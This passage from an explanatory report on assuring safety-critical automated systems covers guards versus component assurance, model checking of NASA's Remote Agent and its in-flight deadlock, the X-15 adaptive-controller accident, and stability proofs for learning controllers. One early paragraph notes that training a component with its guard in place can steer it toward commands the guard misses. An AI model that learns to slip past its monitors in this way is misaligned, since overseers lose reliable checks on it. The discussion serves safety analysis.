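Assurance can then depend mostly on the guards. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with how engineers already handle bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical systems. They accept that a car's guard will often need machine learning to see the road, so they propose giving that guard a simpler or different guard of its own, and so on, down to components that engineers can build and assure conventionally. They also propose restricting each perception component to narrow, well-defined operating conditions and using diverse sensors and methods.

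They contrast this "dependability perspective" with a "trustworthiness perspective", which relies on careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination to assure the AI component itself. Their main criticism is that such work often lacks a realistic assessment of how much harm is possible and therefore how much confidence is needed. Improving the component's average behaviour does not establish a limit on how often it fails.

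The best argument for assuring the component itself is that guards work poorly for some tasks. An interlocking has a short list of forbidden states, but no such list exists for a language model that gives medical advice. A guard that could judge the advice would need much the same medical knowledge as the model. If the guard is another model trained on similar text, the two may share misconceptions, as the coding agents shared their mistake about circles. A guard that only recognises obviously dangerous phrases will miss subtle errors and may block useful answers. In such uses, most of the safety has to come from the component.

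Arithmetic shows why engineers may need both. If a component issues dangerous commands at a rate $a$ per hour and its guard misses a fraction $m$ of them, dangerous commands get through at the rate $am$. To reach $10^{-9}$ per hour with a guard that misses one in 10,000, the component may issue at most one dangerous command in 100,000 hours. For 99% confidence in each figure, the component has to run for 460,000 hours without issuing a dangerous command, and the guard has to stop 46,000 of them in a row. A large fleet of test vehicles could complete the first test in weeks. Both tests might be practical, whereas testing the whole system directly would take 4.6 billion hours.

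The 46,000 commands are hard to obtain because they have to resemble those that this component would issue when it fails, and it fails so rarely that it supplies almost none. Engineers would have to invent them, and would probably think of mistakes they had already considered when designing the guard. The problem gets worse if developers train the component with the guard in place and reward it for every command that gets through. Training may then steer it towards the commands that the guard misses, and the value of $m$ measured beforehand would no longer apply.

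Bloomfield and Rushby do not claim that guards are always enough. They see a spectrum between the two perspectives, with designers choosing how much credit to give the AI component, and they think both perspectives have merit when applied well. They also warn that many disasters happen even though every component works as specified, because nobody foresaw how the components would interact. A guard on one component offers little protection against such disasters. The boundary of the analysis has to include the people and organisations around the system, and it is easy to draw that boundary too narrowly when the AI can use natural language.

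## Verifying the software that flew a spacecraft

In May 1999 an AI program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe on its way to an asteroid. As a safeguard, a single command from the ground or from the probe's conventional fault-protection software could switch it off. This protected the probe, but the experiment would still fail if Remote Agent stopped working, so its developers at NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested it for about a year. A separate group at Ames also searched part of it for bugs with a model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of a simplified copy of the software. Despite this work, Remote Agent got stuck within a day of taking control.

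### Planner, executive and diagnosis

Ground controllers usually operate a probe by sending it long lists of timed commands. Remote Agent instead accepted goals, such as an hour of navigation work every day and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes its three main parts: a planner, an executive and a diagnosis system called Livingstone.

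The planner turns goals into a plan using a model of the spacecraft. Deep Space 1 found its position by photographing asteroids, and the model includes the requirement that the camera point at an asteroid while photographing it. The planner therefore adds a turn, after getting the turn's duration from the attitude-control software. Thrusting requires 2,416 watts and a constant heading, so the planner cannot schedule a turn during thrusting. When its choices conflict, it goes back and tries others. On the probe's slow processor, making a plan took 50 to 90 minutes.

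The executive carries out the plan. It breaks an activity such as "take navigation pictures" into individual commands, runs several tasks at once and monitors the conditions they depend on, for instance that the camera stays on.

Livingstone works out the state of the hardware using a model of the spacecraft that lists each component's modes, including the ways it can fail. A switch, for example, can be on, off, stuck on or stuck off, and the sensor that reports its position can also be stuck. For each mode, the model gives the expected readings in rough terms such as "current is flowing". After each command, Livingstone looks for the most probable combination of modes that agrees with the actual readings.

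Suppose the executive has commanded the camera off, but the switch sensor still reads "on" and the current sensor still detects current. A stuck switch would explain both readings. If the switch had worked, both sensors would have to be wrong. If each component fails with a probability of one in 1,000 (an invented figure), a stuck switch is about 1,000 times as probable as two failed sensors. If the current had stopped but the switch sensor still read "on", a failed sensor would be the better explanation.

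The model contained 12 switches with seven modes each and 12 switch sensors with four modes each. These alone allow $(7\times4)^{12}$ combinations, about $2\times10^{17}$, which is far too many to try one by one. Livingstone starts with the most probable combination. If that combination contradicts the readings, Livingstone identifies the modes responsible and skips all other combinations that contain them. It uses the same search to find the best commands for repairing the problem or working around it.

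### A camera that would not switch off

The developers could not count on a real failure occurring during the experiment, so they simulated four by feeding Remote Agent false readings. In the first, on 17 May, the camera appeared to be stuck in the "on" position.

The plan called for the camera to be off, and the executive sent the command to switch it off. Livingstone predicted the readings that should follow and, when the actual readings did not match, inferred that the switch was still on. The executive requested a repair, and the two programs repeatedly tried to switch the camera off. When these attempts failed, Livingstone reported the switch as permanently stuck.

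The executive then abandoned the plan, because later activities might also have depended on the camera being off. It put the spacecraft into a safe standby state, reported to the planner that the camera was on, and requested a new plan. The planner produced one that left the camera on and allowed for the power it used. The executive then left standby and resumed execution without help from the ground.

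The other failures, on 21 May, involved an electronics unit that needed resetting, a faulty sensor and a thruster that would not fire. Remote Agent handled all of them. The results show that its three parts worked together in flight, but they provide little evidence about unforeseen failures because the team had chosen and rehearsed these ones.

### Testing plans and timings

Remote Agent could meet far more situations than anyone could test. The goals, the state of the hardware, the time of a failure and the length of each turn could all vary, and each combination might lead to a different plan. The most realistic test equipment was also scarce and ran no faster than real time. On one such testbed, the team managed only ten tests in four weeks.

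The team therefore ran most tests on cheap simulators, which could skip over long idle periods. It used the realistic equipment mainly for the expected course of the experiment and for checking that Remote Agent could not harm the probe. Bernard and colleagues give these totals for the formal tests:

| Test equipment | Tests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary workstations | 269 of the planner, on each of six releases |
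| Simple spacecraft simulators | over 300, on each of six releases |
| Flight-type processor with the project's official simulators | 10 |
| Flight-type processor with some spare flight hardware | 10, on each of two releases |
| The project's main testbed | 2 |

Accounts of how many bugs this found differ widely. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) gives 100 to 200 in 18 months, while *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues) reports over 800 in six months. The two papers presumably counted different things.

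To limit the number of planner tests, the team chose them so that every pair of parameter values occurred together in at least one test. These tests found many bugs, but the method can miss bugs that depend on three parameters. If three parameters take ten values each, 100 well-chosen tests can cover every pair but only 100 of the 1,000 combinations of three. A bug that needs one particular combination therefore has a 90% chance of being missed.

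A similar problem arose in early 1999, when the planner sometimes searched so long that it ran out of time. One such case depended on how long the engine took to start, how soon the next period for navigation pictures began and how long the turn to the first asteroid took. The tests had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. The project had shortened the main experiment from six days to two, which removed the spare time between activities and made planning harder.

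It was too late to redo all the tests, so the team concentrated on when a failure might force the planner to start again. This could happen at any of the 172,800 seconds in two days. The developers identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. They found two more bugs, and estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan for about 0.5% of starting times, or roughly 14 minutes out of the two days. The number of tests was about 2,000 times smaller than the number of possible starting times, not more than four orders of magnitude smaller, as Bernard and colleagues state. The saving depends on the developers having found all the times at which the plan changes.

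Fixing bugs had also become risky, because every change produced a program that nobody had tested as a whole. From January 1999, a board of senior team members voted on each proposed change. It rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten. The team tried to arrange the experiment so that the known bugs that remained would not affect it.

### The same test with different results

A program that runs several tasks at once may give different results even when a test is repeated exactly. The processor switches between tasks, and small differences in timing change the order of their steps. Pecheur's *Model Checking for Autonomy Software* gives an example in which two tasks each read a shared number, add one, and write it back. If the number starts at 0, the result is 2 when one task finishes before the other begins, but 1 when both tasks read the 0 before either writes.

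The steps of two 20-step tasks can interleave in about $1.4\times10^{11}$ different orders. Testers do not control the order and may get nearly the same one every time.

A model checker avoids this problem by choosing the order itself. It also saves work by recording the states it has reached. If each of the two tasks can be at any of 21 points (before its first step or after any of the 20), there are only $21\times21=441$ pairs of positions. Many orders lead to the same pair, and if the variables also have the same values, the same steps can follow, so the checker explores that state only once. When it finds a violation, it prints the sequence of steps that led there so that programmers can replay it.

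The number of states still grows quickly. A program with $K$ tasks of $N$ states each can have up to $N^K$ states, before counting shared variables. Ten tasks with 21 states each could produce over $10^{13}$. Engineers call this the state explosion, and because of it they usually have to check a simplified version of the program.

### What SPIN found in 1997

In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, the Ames group tried the method on the executive using SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs. SPIN could not read Lisp, the executive's programming language, so the researchers rewrote the relevant part by hand in PROMELA, SPIN's input language. They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines of PROMELA by leaving out most details and including only a few tasks.

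They concentrated on the executive's lock table. A task that needs the camera on must first lock the property "camera on", so that no other task can switch the camera off. If the camera goes off anyway, the lock is broken. A database records the actual state of the spacecraft, and a background task called the daemon compares it with the lock table whenever either changes. If the daemon finds a broken lock, it interrupts the tasks that depend on that lock.

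Havelund and colleagues asked SPIN to check two properties. One was that every task releases all its locks before it ends, which they wrote as an assertion at the end of each task. The other was that if a lock is broken, every task that relies on it eventually stops, either by itself or because the daemon interrupts it. In temporal logic, which adds signs for "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) to ordinary logic, this is

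$$\Box(\text{broken}\to\Diamond\,\text{informed}).$$

SPIN checks such a formula by searching for a run that violates it, in this case one where a lock breaks and the tasks are never informed. In a system with finitely many states, an endless run must return to an earlier state, so SPIN looks for a loop that the program can reach and stay in while the tasks remain uninformed.

The search found five bugs. One broke the property about releasing locks, three broke the property about informing tasks, and the last merely made the program do some work twice. The paper's abstract calls all five concurrency errors, but its main text applies the term only to the first four, which arose when tasks interrupted one another at unexpected moments.

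One of these bugs concerned how the daemon goes to sleep. Each change to the database or the lock table increases an event counter and sends a signal that wakes the daemon if it is asleep. Before going to sleep, the daemon compares the counter with the value it remembers, in case something changed while it was working. Suppose both values are 7 and a task is relying on the camera being on:

| Step | Daemon | Rest of the software | Counter |
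|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the locks and finds nothing wrong | | 7 |
| 2 | Compares 7 with 7 and decides to sleep | | 7 |
| 3 | | Records that the camera has gone off, and sends a signal | 8 |
| 4 | Goes to sleep and waits for a signal | | 8 |

The signal in step 3 has no effect because the daemon is still awake. The daemon then sleeps while the task goes on using a camera that is off, and wakes only if something else changes. The daemon would have detected the new counter value if step 3 had come slightly earlier, and the signal would have woken it if step 3 had come slightly later. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting steps 2 and 4 into a critical section, which is code during which the processor may not switch to another task.

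The lock bug was similar. The programmers had protected almost all of the code so that an interrupted task would still release its locks. They had not protected the release itself, so if the daemon interrupted a task during the release, the lock remained in place after the task ended.

Writing the PROMELA version took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one week. Each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds. The Remote Agent programmers said they would probably not have found these bugs otherwise.

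All the bugs in the PROMELA version were also in the Lisp program, so the method raised no false alarms here. It could still have missed bugs, because the researchers had simplified the program by hand and never proved that their version preserved its bugs. An exhaustive search of the PROMELA version could not find a bug in code they had left out, or one that needed more tasks than they had included.

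### Deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. Almost immediately, its planner began backtracking much more than it had the day before in a test under supposedly identical conditions, which alarmed the developers. It still produced a correct plan. The team later found that the asteroid file on the spacecraft differed from the one used on the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort was similar to the objections of people who distrusted autonomous software.

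Remote Agent should have switched off the ion engine by about seven the next morning, but it had not. The probe was healthy and the rest of Remote Agent was running, but the executive was stuck. The team used the executive's low-level commands to collect information, then ended the run with about 70% of its objectives met. That afternoon the team found the cause, a missing critical section.

Two tasks in the executive, A and B, had been taking turns, each signalling the other when it finished its work. Like the daemon in the 1997 example, A compared an event counter with a remembered value before it went to sleep. B's signal arrived after the comparison but before A was asleep, so A missed it, and the two tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for the other. Any later change on the spacecraft would have woken the daemon, but only B could wake A.

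The 1997 study had not covered this code, which the programmers wrote after the study ended. The Ames group was evaluating model checkers and had neither the task nor the resources to verify the whole executive. But the study's results had shown that comparing and then sleeping in separate steps was dangerous. A programming rule against this might have prevented the deadlock without further model checking.

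Nicola Muscettola, one of the developers, told the journalist McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on the ground without seeing the bug. If the conditions had matched those in flight, the team could have been 99% confident after 3,000 clean runs that the bug appears in fewer than about 0.15% of runs. It appeared in the first run in space, so the conditions probably did not match. Most of the 3,000 runs were probably on the simple simulators, because the formal tests included only about 30 on more realistic equipment. Timing depends on the processor and on whatever else it is running, and a simple simulator does not reproduce either.

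The team designed a shorter, six-hour experiment to meet the remaining objectives, and built and tested it within about ten hours. It also wrote a fix for the bug, but the Deep Space 1 project decided not to send it because it needed more testing. The project judged from the ground runs, which had just proved a poor guide, that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours. The team also prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives if the executive got stuck again.

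The second run, on Friday 21 May, did not deadlock, but a message about the ion engine never reached Remote Agent, so its estimate of the engine's state was no longer correct. The error did no harm, and the team reported that the two runs together had met all its objectives.

### A search over one weekend

The Ames group wanted to know whether a model checker could have found the deadlock. On the Friday of the second run, the group received the executive's source code and decided to finish by Monday, when the developers would return. The researchers knew that the failure was related to communication between the planner and the executive, but they didn't know what or where the bug was.

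Some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday they passed these to the others without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning the second group had written a small version in Java and checked it with Java PathFinder, a new tool that translated Java programs into PROMELA for SPIN. Java PathFinder reported the same deadlock that had occurred in flight.

Once the researchers had narrowed the search, simplifying the code took only about two hours, compared with 12 person-weeks in 1997. But members of both groups found the bug mainly by recognising its pattern from the earlier study, and the model checker then confirmed that it could cause a deadlock. The weekend's work shows that a model checker can quickly settle a specific suspicion. It is much weaker evidence that the group would have found the bug before the flight, without knowing that the software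 had failed or which communication was involved.

The researchers also had to simplify the Java version by hand. An event counter that can grow forever gives the program infinitely many states, so they made it go back to 0 after 2. They had no proof that this preserved every bug. After three events the counter returns to its old value, so a task checking it would not detect them.

They later built a tool that replaced the counters with true-or-false facts, such as "the task's remembered value equals the event counter". If this fact is true, a new event makes it false. Where the facts do not determine what happens next, the model checker tries both possibilities. The simplified program can do everything the real one can and perhaps more, so it may cause false alarms. A user still had to choose suitable facts, but software worked out the consequences and checked them.

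### Is the engine right, or the model?

The planner and Livingstone each consist of a reasoning engine and a model of the spacecraft. The engine is a general search program that many missions can share, while engineers write a new model for each spacecraft. Pecheur recommended verifying the engine and the model in different ways. Experts could prove the engine correct once, and other engineers could then rely on it as programmers rely on a compiler. The engineers who wrote each new model would run it through an automatic model checker, which they could use without being experts in verification.

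Livingstone's models suited this approach because they already described each component as a small set of modes with rules for moving between them. Researchers at Ames and Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that translated them into the language of SMV, another model checker. For a valve that is closed when it receives the command to open, the translation says

$$(\text{mode}=\text{closed}\land\text{command}=\text{open})\to\text{next mode}\in\{\text{open},\ \text{stuck open},\ \text{stuck closed}\}.$$

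An engineer might then use SMV to check whether the valve is always closed when the tank is empty. SMV would produce a counterexample in which the valve sticks open and the tank then runs dry. The engineer could then decide whether that is a mistake in the model, a danger in the spacecraft, or a failure that the property should have excluded.

SMV can handle many more states than a checker that stores each one separately, because it represents whole sets of states by formulas. In a system with 100 true-or-false variables, the formula "the tank is empty and the valve is open" describes $2^{98}$ states. Pecheur reported that such checkers could handle $10^{50}$ states or more, although the formulas can also grow too large. The translator's first trial was on a controller for a plant that would make rocket fuel on Mars.

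Planner models were harder to check. Researchers translated a small sample by hand and compared three checkers on it. SMV took about 0.05 seconds, while SPIN and Murphi, a Stanford tool, took around 30 seconds. The researchers had left out all timing, so these checks could not have found the planner's late problems in 1999, which came from the lengths of turns and other activities. Another researcher was working on timed versions with a checker that included clocks.

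The developers' records support checking engines and models separately. About 45% of the planner's problem reports concerned its model, and less than 10% concerned its engine. The team had therefore concentrated its tests on the models, assuming that these tests would also exercise the engines. But the flaw that caused the deadlock was in the executive's engine, its general code for running plans. Bernard and colleagues concluded that engines deserve thorough formal verification before anyone builds models for them, and that several missions could share the cost.

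Even a correct engine with a correct model can reach a wrong conclusion. If a closed valve and an empty tank both produce a reading of zero flow, Livingstone will report whichever is more probable, and will sometimes be wrong because the sensors cannot distinguish them. A related problem occurred on 21 May, when a message was lost and Remote Agent was reasoning from incomplete information.

Model checking the engine and the model together would catch more of these problems, but Pecheur considered it very hard because the combination has so many states. He instead proposed running the real controller with a simulated spacecraft. A checking program would save the state of both at each decision point, try one failure, then go back and try another. This avoids simplifying the controller by hand, but the simulator still has to be accurate, and it is feasible to test only a limited set of situations.

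All of these methods assume that the system stays the same after the check. Remote Agent met this condition because it could not learn, as its manager Doug Bernard told McHale. It made new plans in flight, but with engines and models that the team had fixed beforehand. In *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, Pecheur considered advance verification problematic for software that changes its own behaviour. He suggested that such software might verify each change on board before adopting it, but warned that time and memory would be very tight. Remote Agent's flight gave no evidence about whether this approach could work, and the program had little memory to spare for it, having reached 29 of its 32 megabytes in ground tests.

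### Model checking spacecraft designs in 2025

Engineers have since used SPIN on other space software, including critical parts of the software for the Mars Science Laboratory, which landed the Curiosity rover. In *Model Checking of Spacecraft Operational Designs*, a 2025 study led from the German Aerospace Center, Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues measured how large a design current model checkers could handle. They modeled how a satellite switches between operating modes, with a separate state machine for each component. They then enlarged the model by copying components and gave each checker 30 minutes and 10 gigabytes of memory.

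When the state machines exchanged no messages, SPIN could check for deadlocks in designs with up to 27 of them. Checkers that represent sets of states by formulas, as SMV does, could handle the largest design, which had 254 state machines and $5.9\times10^{78}$ states. When the machines exchanged messages and senders had to wait until the receiver was ready, only one checker could handle the largest design. If messages could queue, the limit fell to between 26 and 37 state machines, depending on the length of the queue.

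Chrszon and colleagues argue that this is enough for most early designs, which are usually much smaller than their largest one. Their evidence comes from a single design with many copied parts, so a more varied satellite might be harder to check. They found several real deadlocks while writing the model, some caused by contradictory design rules that were not obvious from the diagrams.

Their tool needs no manual simplification because engineers describe the design as state machines from the start. The Ames group had to extract its simplified version from finished Lisp code, which took most of the effort in 1997. But checking an early design cannot catch mistakes that programmers make later. The deadlock on Deep Space 1 came from a few lines of code, and a correct diagram of the executive could easily have shown "check for events, then wait" as a single step.

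## Controllers that keep learning in operation

Unlike Remote Agent, an adaptive controller changes its own parameters in flight. NASA learned from the X-15 rocket aircraft how this can go wrong, three decades before Remote Agent flew.

### A gain that set itself

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 14 kilometres, and the aircraft's rocket could then take it above 100 kilometres. At that height the tail surfaces had almost no air to push against, but on the way down the same tail movement turned the aircraft more and more sharply, so no single gain suited both conditions. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. The third had the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that set them automatically.

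The MH-96 compared the rate of rotation the pilot wanted with the actual rate, multiplied the difference by the gain, and moved the tail accordingly. A higher gain makes an aircraft follow commands more closely until, at a critical value, the loop starts to oscillate, much as a loudspeaker whistles when someone turns the microphone up too far. The MH-96 searched for that value by raising the gain while a small oscillation at a characteristic frequency stayed below a preset level, and lowering it when the oscillation grew. This method required no measurements of the outside air and no accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

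NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights from December 1961 onwards. Pilots preferred the system for flights out of the atmosphere. Technicians once coated one side of the tail with over a centimetre of experimental material, and the pilots noticed no difference in handling. In a simulator, the system compensated for changes that would otherwise have made the aircraft unflyable.

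The gain changer's weakness was that it relied on one signal to assess the whole loop. Turbulence, stick movements and electrical noise could all resemble the oscillation, and the gain then dropped when the pilot needed it. The gain could also climb too far, because slack between the controls and the tail kept small oscillations from reaching the tail. A larger movement then took up the slack and closed a loop that was already unstable. Engineers had first tried the concept on the F-101 fighter, which had much less slack, so those tests had not exposed the problem.

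The tail could move at no more than 26 degrees per second. When a large command required faster movement, the tail lagged, and the lag could sustain an oscillation. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so an oscillation in pitch could leave no movement available for roll. Pilots briefly lost control of roll in this way on two flights.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the loss of the third X-15, piloted by Michael Adams, to an experiment in a wing-tip pod. The experiment's motor had worked at lower altitudes. NASA (2015) reports that the designers did not know it contained a high-voltage component, which produced electric arcs in thin air.

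| Time after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | The motor starts arcing, and electrical noise disturbs the aircraft's systems for almost three minutes |
| 2 min 21 s | Adams reports that he has lost automatic damping in pitch and roll |
| 2 min 58 s | Adams takes manual control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in near-vacuum |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
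| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 starts driving the tail back and forth at its maximum speed |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and that loads from the final oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They list several other contributing causes. The main attitude display had two modes, and Adams apparently misread it as being in the usual one. Ground controllers had clear signs of malfunction but told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin. Adams should also have disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, which Barshi and colleagues think would probably have prevented the oscillation. They also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission.

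The adaptive controller did not start the accident, but it removed the last chance of recovery. The electrical noise had stopped 44 seconds before the oscillation began, so the oscillation cannot have been a direct response to it. The aircraft was tumbling after the spin, and the MH-96 commanded more from the tail than it could deliver. NASA's engineers knew about this form of instability from the two earlier incidents.

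*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* instead attributes the accident to the limits of 1960s theory. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the accident, then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, and the simulated aircraft recovered. They claim that with such a controller all of the programme's roughly 200 flights would have been safe, which goes well beyond their evidence. They had no flight recordings, and they modelled the electrical disturbance as a permanent 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, whereas the real disturbance ended before the spin. They also describe a limit on how far the simulated tail could move but none on how fast, and the speed limit was essential to the real oscillation.

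Describing-function analysis, an older technique, might have served the designers better. The analyst treats a part that saturates as an amplifier whose gain and delay depend on the size of the oscillation, then looks for sizes at which the loop will keep oscillating. Jeb Orr, who took part in NASA's later review, used the technique to explain the oscillation and thought designers relying only on simulation might have missed the problem. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), the accident was still the only one in aerospace to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control, although few such vehicles had carried crews.

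### What adaptation does to test results

The aircraft had survived 64 flights. At 99% confidence, that record shows only that fewer than about 7% of flights would end in its loss. Even that bound assumes that later flights resemble the earlier ones, and the last flight had a new source of electrical noise.

Learning weakens such evidence further, because the hours flown before a change tested a version of the controller that no longer exists. Engineers can treat the program and its learning rule together as one fixed system, but then they have to test whole histories of learning. A history lasts one flight if the controller starts afresh each time, but a year if it keeps what it has learned for a year, so testing a thousand of these longer histories would take a thousand aircraft-years.

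The operational profile can shift too, even if the weather and the missions stay the same. A controller's outputs affect its next inputs because they move the aircraft. A controller that has become more aggressive since testing reaches speeds and angles that the tested version never reached, and it may have learned nothing useful about them.

A change that the controller learns can itself be a fault. A burst of sensor noise soon stops affecting a simple controller with fixed gains, but it may leave a learning controller with a wrong gain, which the controller will keep using long after the sensor has recovered. This fault arises in flight and not from a programmer's mistake, so no inspection before take-off could have found it.

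A system can be stable at each fixed gain in the permitted range and unstable when the gain changes, so testing every gain separately isn't enough. Similarly, a child's swing comes to rest if the child stays seated or stays standing, but goes higher if the child alternates between the two at the right moments. Stengel therefore required that a controller that reconfigures itself after a failure be robust enough to keep the system safe during the adaptation.

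### A proof that the gain will settle

Control theorists looked for proofs that would cover the changing gain itself. In the simplest case, a single number $x$ measures how far the aircraft is from where it should be:

$$\dot x=ax+u,\qquad u=-kx,\qquad \dot k=gx^2,\qquad g>0.$$

A dot means a rate of change. The constant $a$ is unknown and positive, so without control any deviation grows. The control $u$ pushes back with gain $k$, and the gain rises as long as there is a deviation. Once $k$ exceeds $a$, the deviation shrinks. To show that neither quantity can run away, the proof uses a function that behaves like stored energy:

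$$V=\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2g},$$

where $k^*$ is any fixed number greater than $a$. Its rate of change is

$$\dot V=x(ax-kx)+(k-k^*)x^2=(a-k^*)x^2.$$

The terms with the changing gain cancel. Since $k^*$ is greater than $a$, $V$ never increases, so $x$ and $k$ stay bounded. $V$ also can't fall below zero, which limits the total of $x^2$ over all time. Because $x$ can't change arbitrarily fast, that total can be finite only if $x$ goes to zero. The controller doesn't use the value of $a$ or $k^*$.

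The path can even be calculated exactly. With $k^*=a$ in the formula, $\dot V$ is zero and $V$ stays constant. For $a=1$, $g=1$, a starting deviation of 1 and a starting gain of 0, this gives

$$x^2+(k-1)^2=2.$$

The deviation grows to 1.41 as the gain rises to 1, then decays as the gain settles at 2.41. This final gain works, but it is not an estimate of $a$, because it depends on the starting deviation.

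The proof also assumes that the control pushes in the expected direction. If the actuator is connected backwards, the deviation raises the gain, the higher gain enlarges the deviation, and both keep growing. The textbook *Adaptive Control* lists the sign of the control's effect among the things standard designs assume are known, along with the delay and an upper limit on the complexity of the plant (the system under control).

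### Drift and the Rohrs counterexample

Now add a constant disturbance $d$, such as a steady side wind:

$$\dot x=ax-kx+d.$$

When $k$ is well above $a$, the deviation settles near $d/(k-a)$. This is small but never zero, so the gain keeps rising, approximately as

$$k\approx a+(3gd^2t)^{1/3}.$$

With $a$, $g$ and $d$ all equal to 1, the gain is about 6.6 after a minute and 23 after an hour, and it keeps growing without limit. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes this parameter drift as a form of wind-up, in which the controller keeps accumulating an error it cannot remove. The deviation $x$ shrinks all the time, so anyone watching only $x$ would think the controller was improving.

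In this equation a high gain does no harm. In a real machine it eventually does, because every model leaves out some fast behaviour, such as the lag of an actuator or the bending of a wing. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how serious this could be. Their designer models the plant as $\dot y=-y+2u$, which is stable under any positive feedback gain. The actual plant has two further, much faster terms in its response. With feedback $u=-ky$, its motion is governed by the roots of

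$$s^3+31s^2+259s+229+458k=0.$$

A cubic of this form is stable only if the product of its second and third coefficients exceeds the last one. Here this requires $31\times259>229+458k$, or $k<17.03$. If the earlier example had a similar limit at 17, a steady wind would push the gain past it in about 23 minutes.

Rohrs and colleagues found that either of two inputs could drive the gain up without bound: a disturbance of the measured output, constant or at any frequency, or an oscillating command at particular frequencies. At about 16 radians per second (2.6 cycles per second), the actual plant responds half a cycle late, which the simple model can never do, and the adaptation then moves the gain in the wrong direction. They concluded that engineers could not use the published algorithms with confidence on real plants. When Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published the work in a journal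 under the same title, the editor added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström because the work had caused so much discussion.

Several remedies already existed or soon followed. A dead zone stops adaptation when the deviation is small. If the gain rises only while $|x|$ is above 0.2, a disturbance of 1 raises the gain to about 6, where it stays. But a disturbance of 4 raises it to about 21, so the designer has to know how large disturbances can be.

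Leakage pulls the gain back towards zero all the time:

$$\dot k=gx^2-\sigma k.$$

With $\sigma=0.01$ and a disturbance of 1, the gain settles at about 5.3. The drawback appears in calm air, where there is no disturbance and the gain decays until it no longer stabilises the aircraft. The deviation then grows, and the gain recovers. After some slow oscillation, $x$ settles at 0.1 instead of zero.

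Projection keeps the gain within a fixed range. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that a one-variable system then stays bounded, for any command, under a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the Rohrs example. The range has to include a gain high enough to stabilise the plant and exclude gains that excite its fast dynamics. To choose it, an engineer has to know something about the behaviour that the model omits, even though adaptation was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

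### From one gain to a neural network

A neural-network controller may adapt hundreds of weights instead of one gain, but the proof has the same structure. Let the plant be $\dot x=f(x)+u$, where $f$ is an unknown curve. The network approximates $f$ by a sum $\sum_i w_i\varphi_i(x)$ of fixed bell-shaped functions $\varphi_i$, each centred on a different value of $x$. The controller subtracts this estimate and adds ordinary feedback:

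$$u=-\sum_i w_i\varphi_i(x)-kx,\qquad \dot w_i=g\,\varphi_i(x)\,x.$$

Let $w_i^*$ be the best possible weights and $\varepsilon(x)$ the error that remains even with them. The same kind of energy function, with a term for every weight, gives

$$\dot V=-kx^2+\varepsilon(x)\,x.$$

If the network could represent $f$ perfectly, $\varepsilon$ would be zero and $x$ would go to zero as before. Otherwise $V$ is certain to fall only while $|x|$ is larger than $|\varepsilon|/k$. With an error of at most 0.2 and a feedback gain of 2, the weights can drift while $x$ is within 0.1 of zero.

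Robert Sanner and Jean-Jacques Slotine developed this approach in *Gaussian Networks for Direct Adaptive Control* (1992). They proved that their controller was stable and that its errors shrank to a small range around zero. The controller stopped adapting inside that range, and a conventional robust controller took over when the plant left the region covered by the network. The proof requires a known limit on how sharply $f$ can vary, because this limit determines how closely the bell curves must be spaced. Ten curves may be enough for one variable, but a grid with ten along each of six variables needs a million.

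Frank Lewis, Aydin Yesildirek and Kai Liu extended the guarantees to networks that also learn their hidden weights, in *Multilayer Neural-Net Robot Controller with Guaranteed Tracking Performance* (1996). Ordinary backpropagation was not enough, because the output depends nonlinearly on the hidden weights, so terms in the proof no longer cancel exactly. They added correction terms, including one that works like leakage, and an extra control signal to cover the remaining error. The network needed no training beforehand, because conventional feedback held the arm steady while the network learned. Their theorem bounds the tracking error and the weights, but it assumes a rigid arm, a limit on the size of the ideal weights, and motors that always deliver the commanded force.

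The network only has to cancel $f$ along the path the machine follows, so neither theorem guarantees that it learns $f$. After an hour of level flight, the weights may be excellent for level flight but useless for a steep turn, so the controller has to learn during the turn.

### Learning in flight on the X-36 and F-15

The first of the well-known flight trials used the X-36, a remotely piloted, 28%-scale version of a tailless fighter. Boeing and the US Air Force Research Laboratory flew it twice in December 1998 with a controller from the RESTORE programme. The controller used an approximate model of the aircraft to calculate which movements of the control surfaces would produce the desired motion, a method called dynamic inversion. A neural network learned in flight to correct errors in that calculation. Software simulated control-surface failures during the flights, and the controller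 compensated for them.

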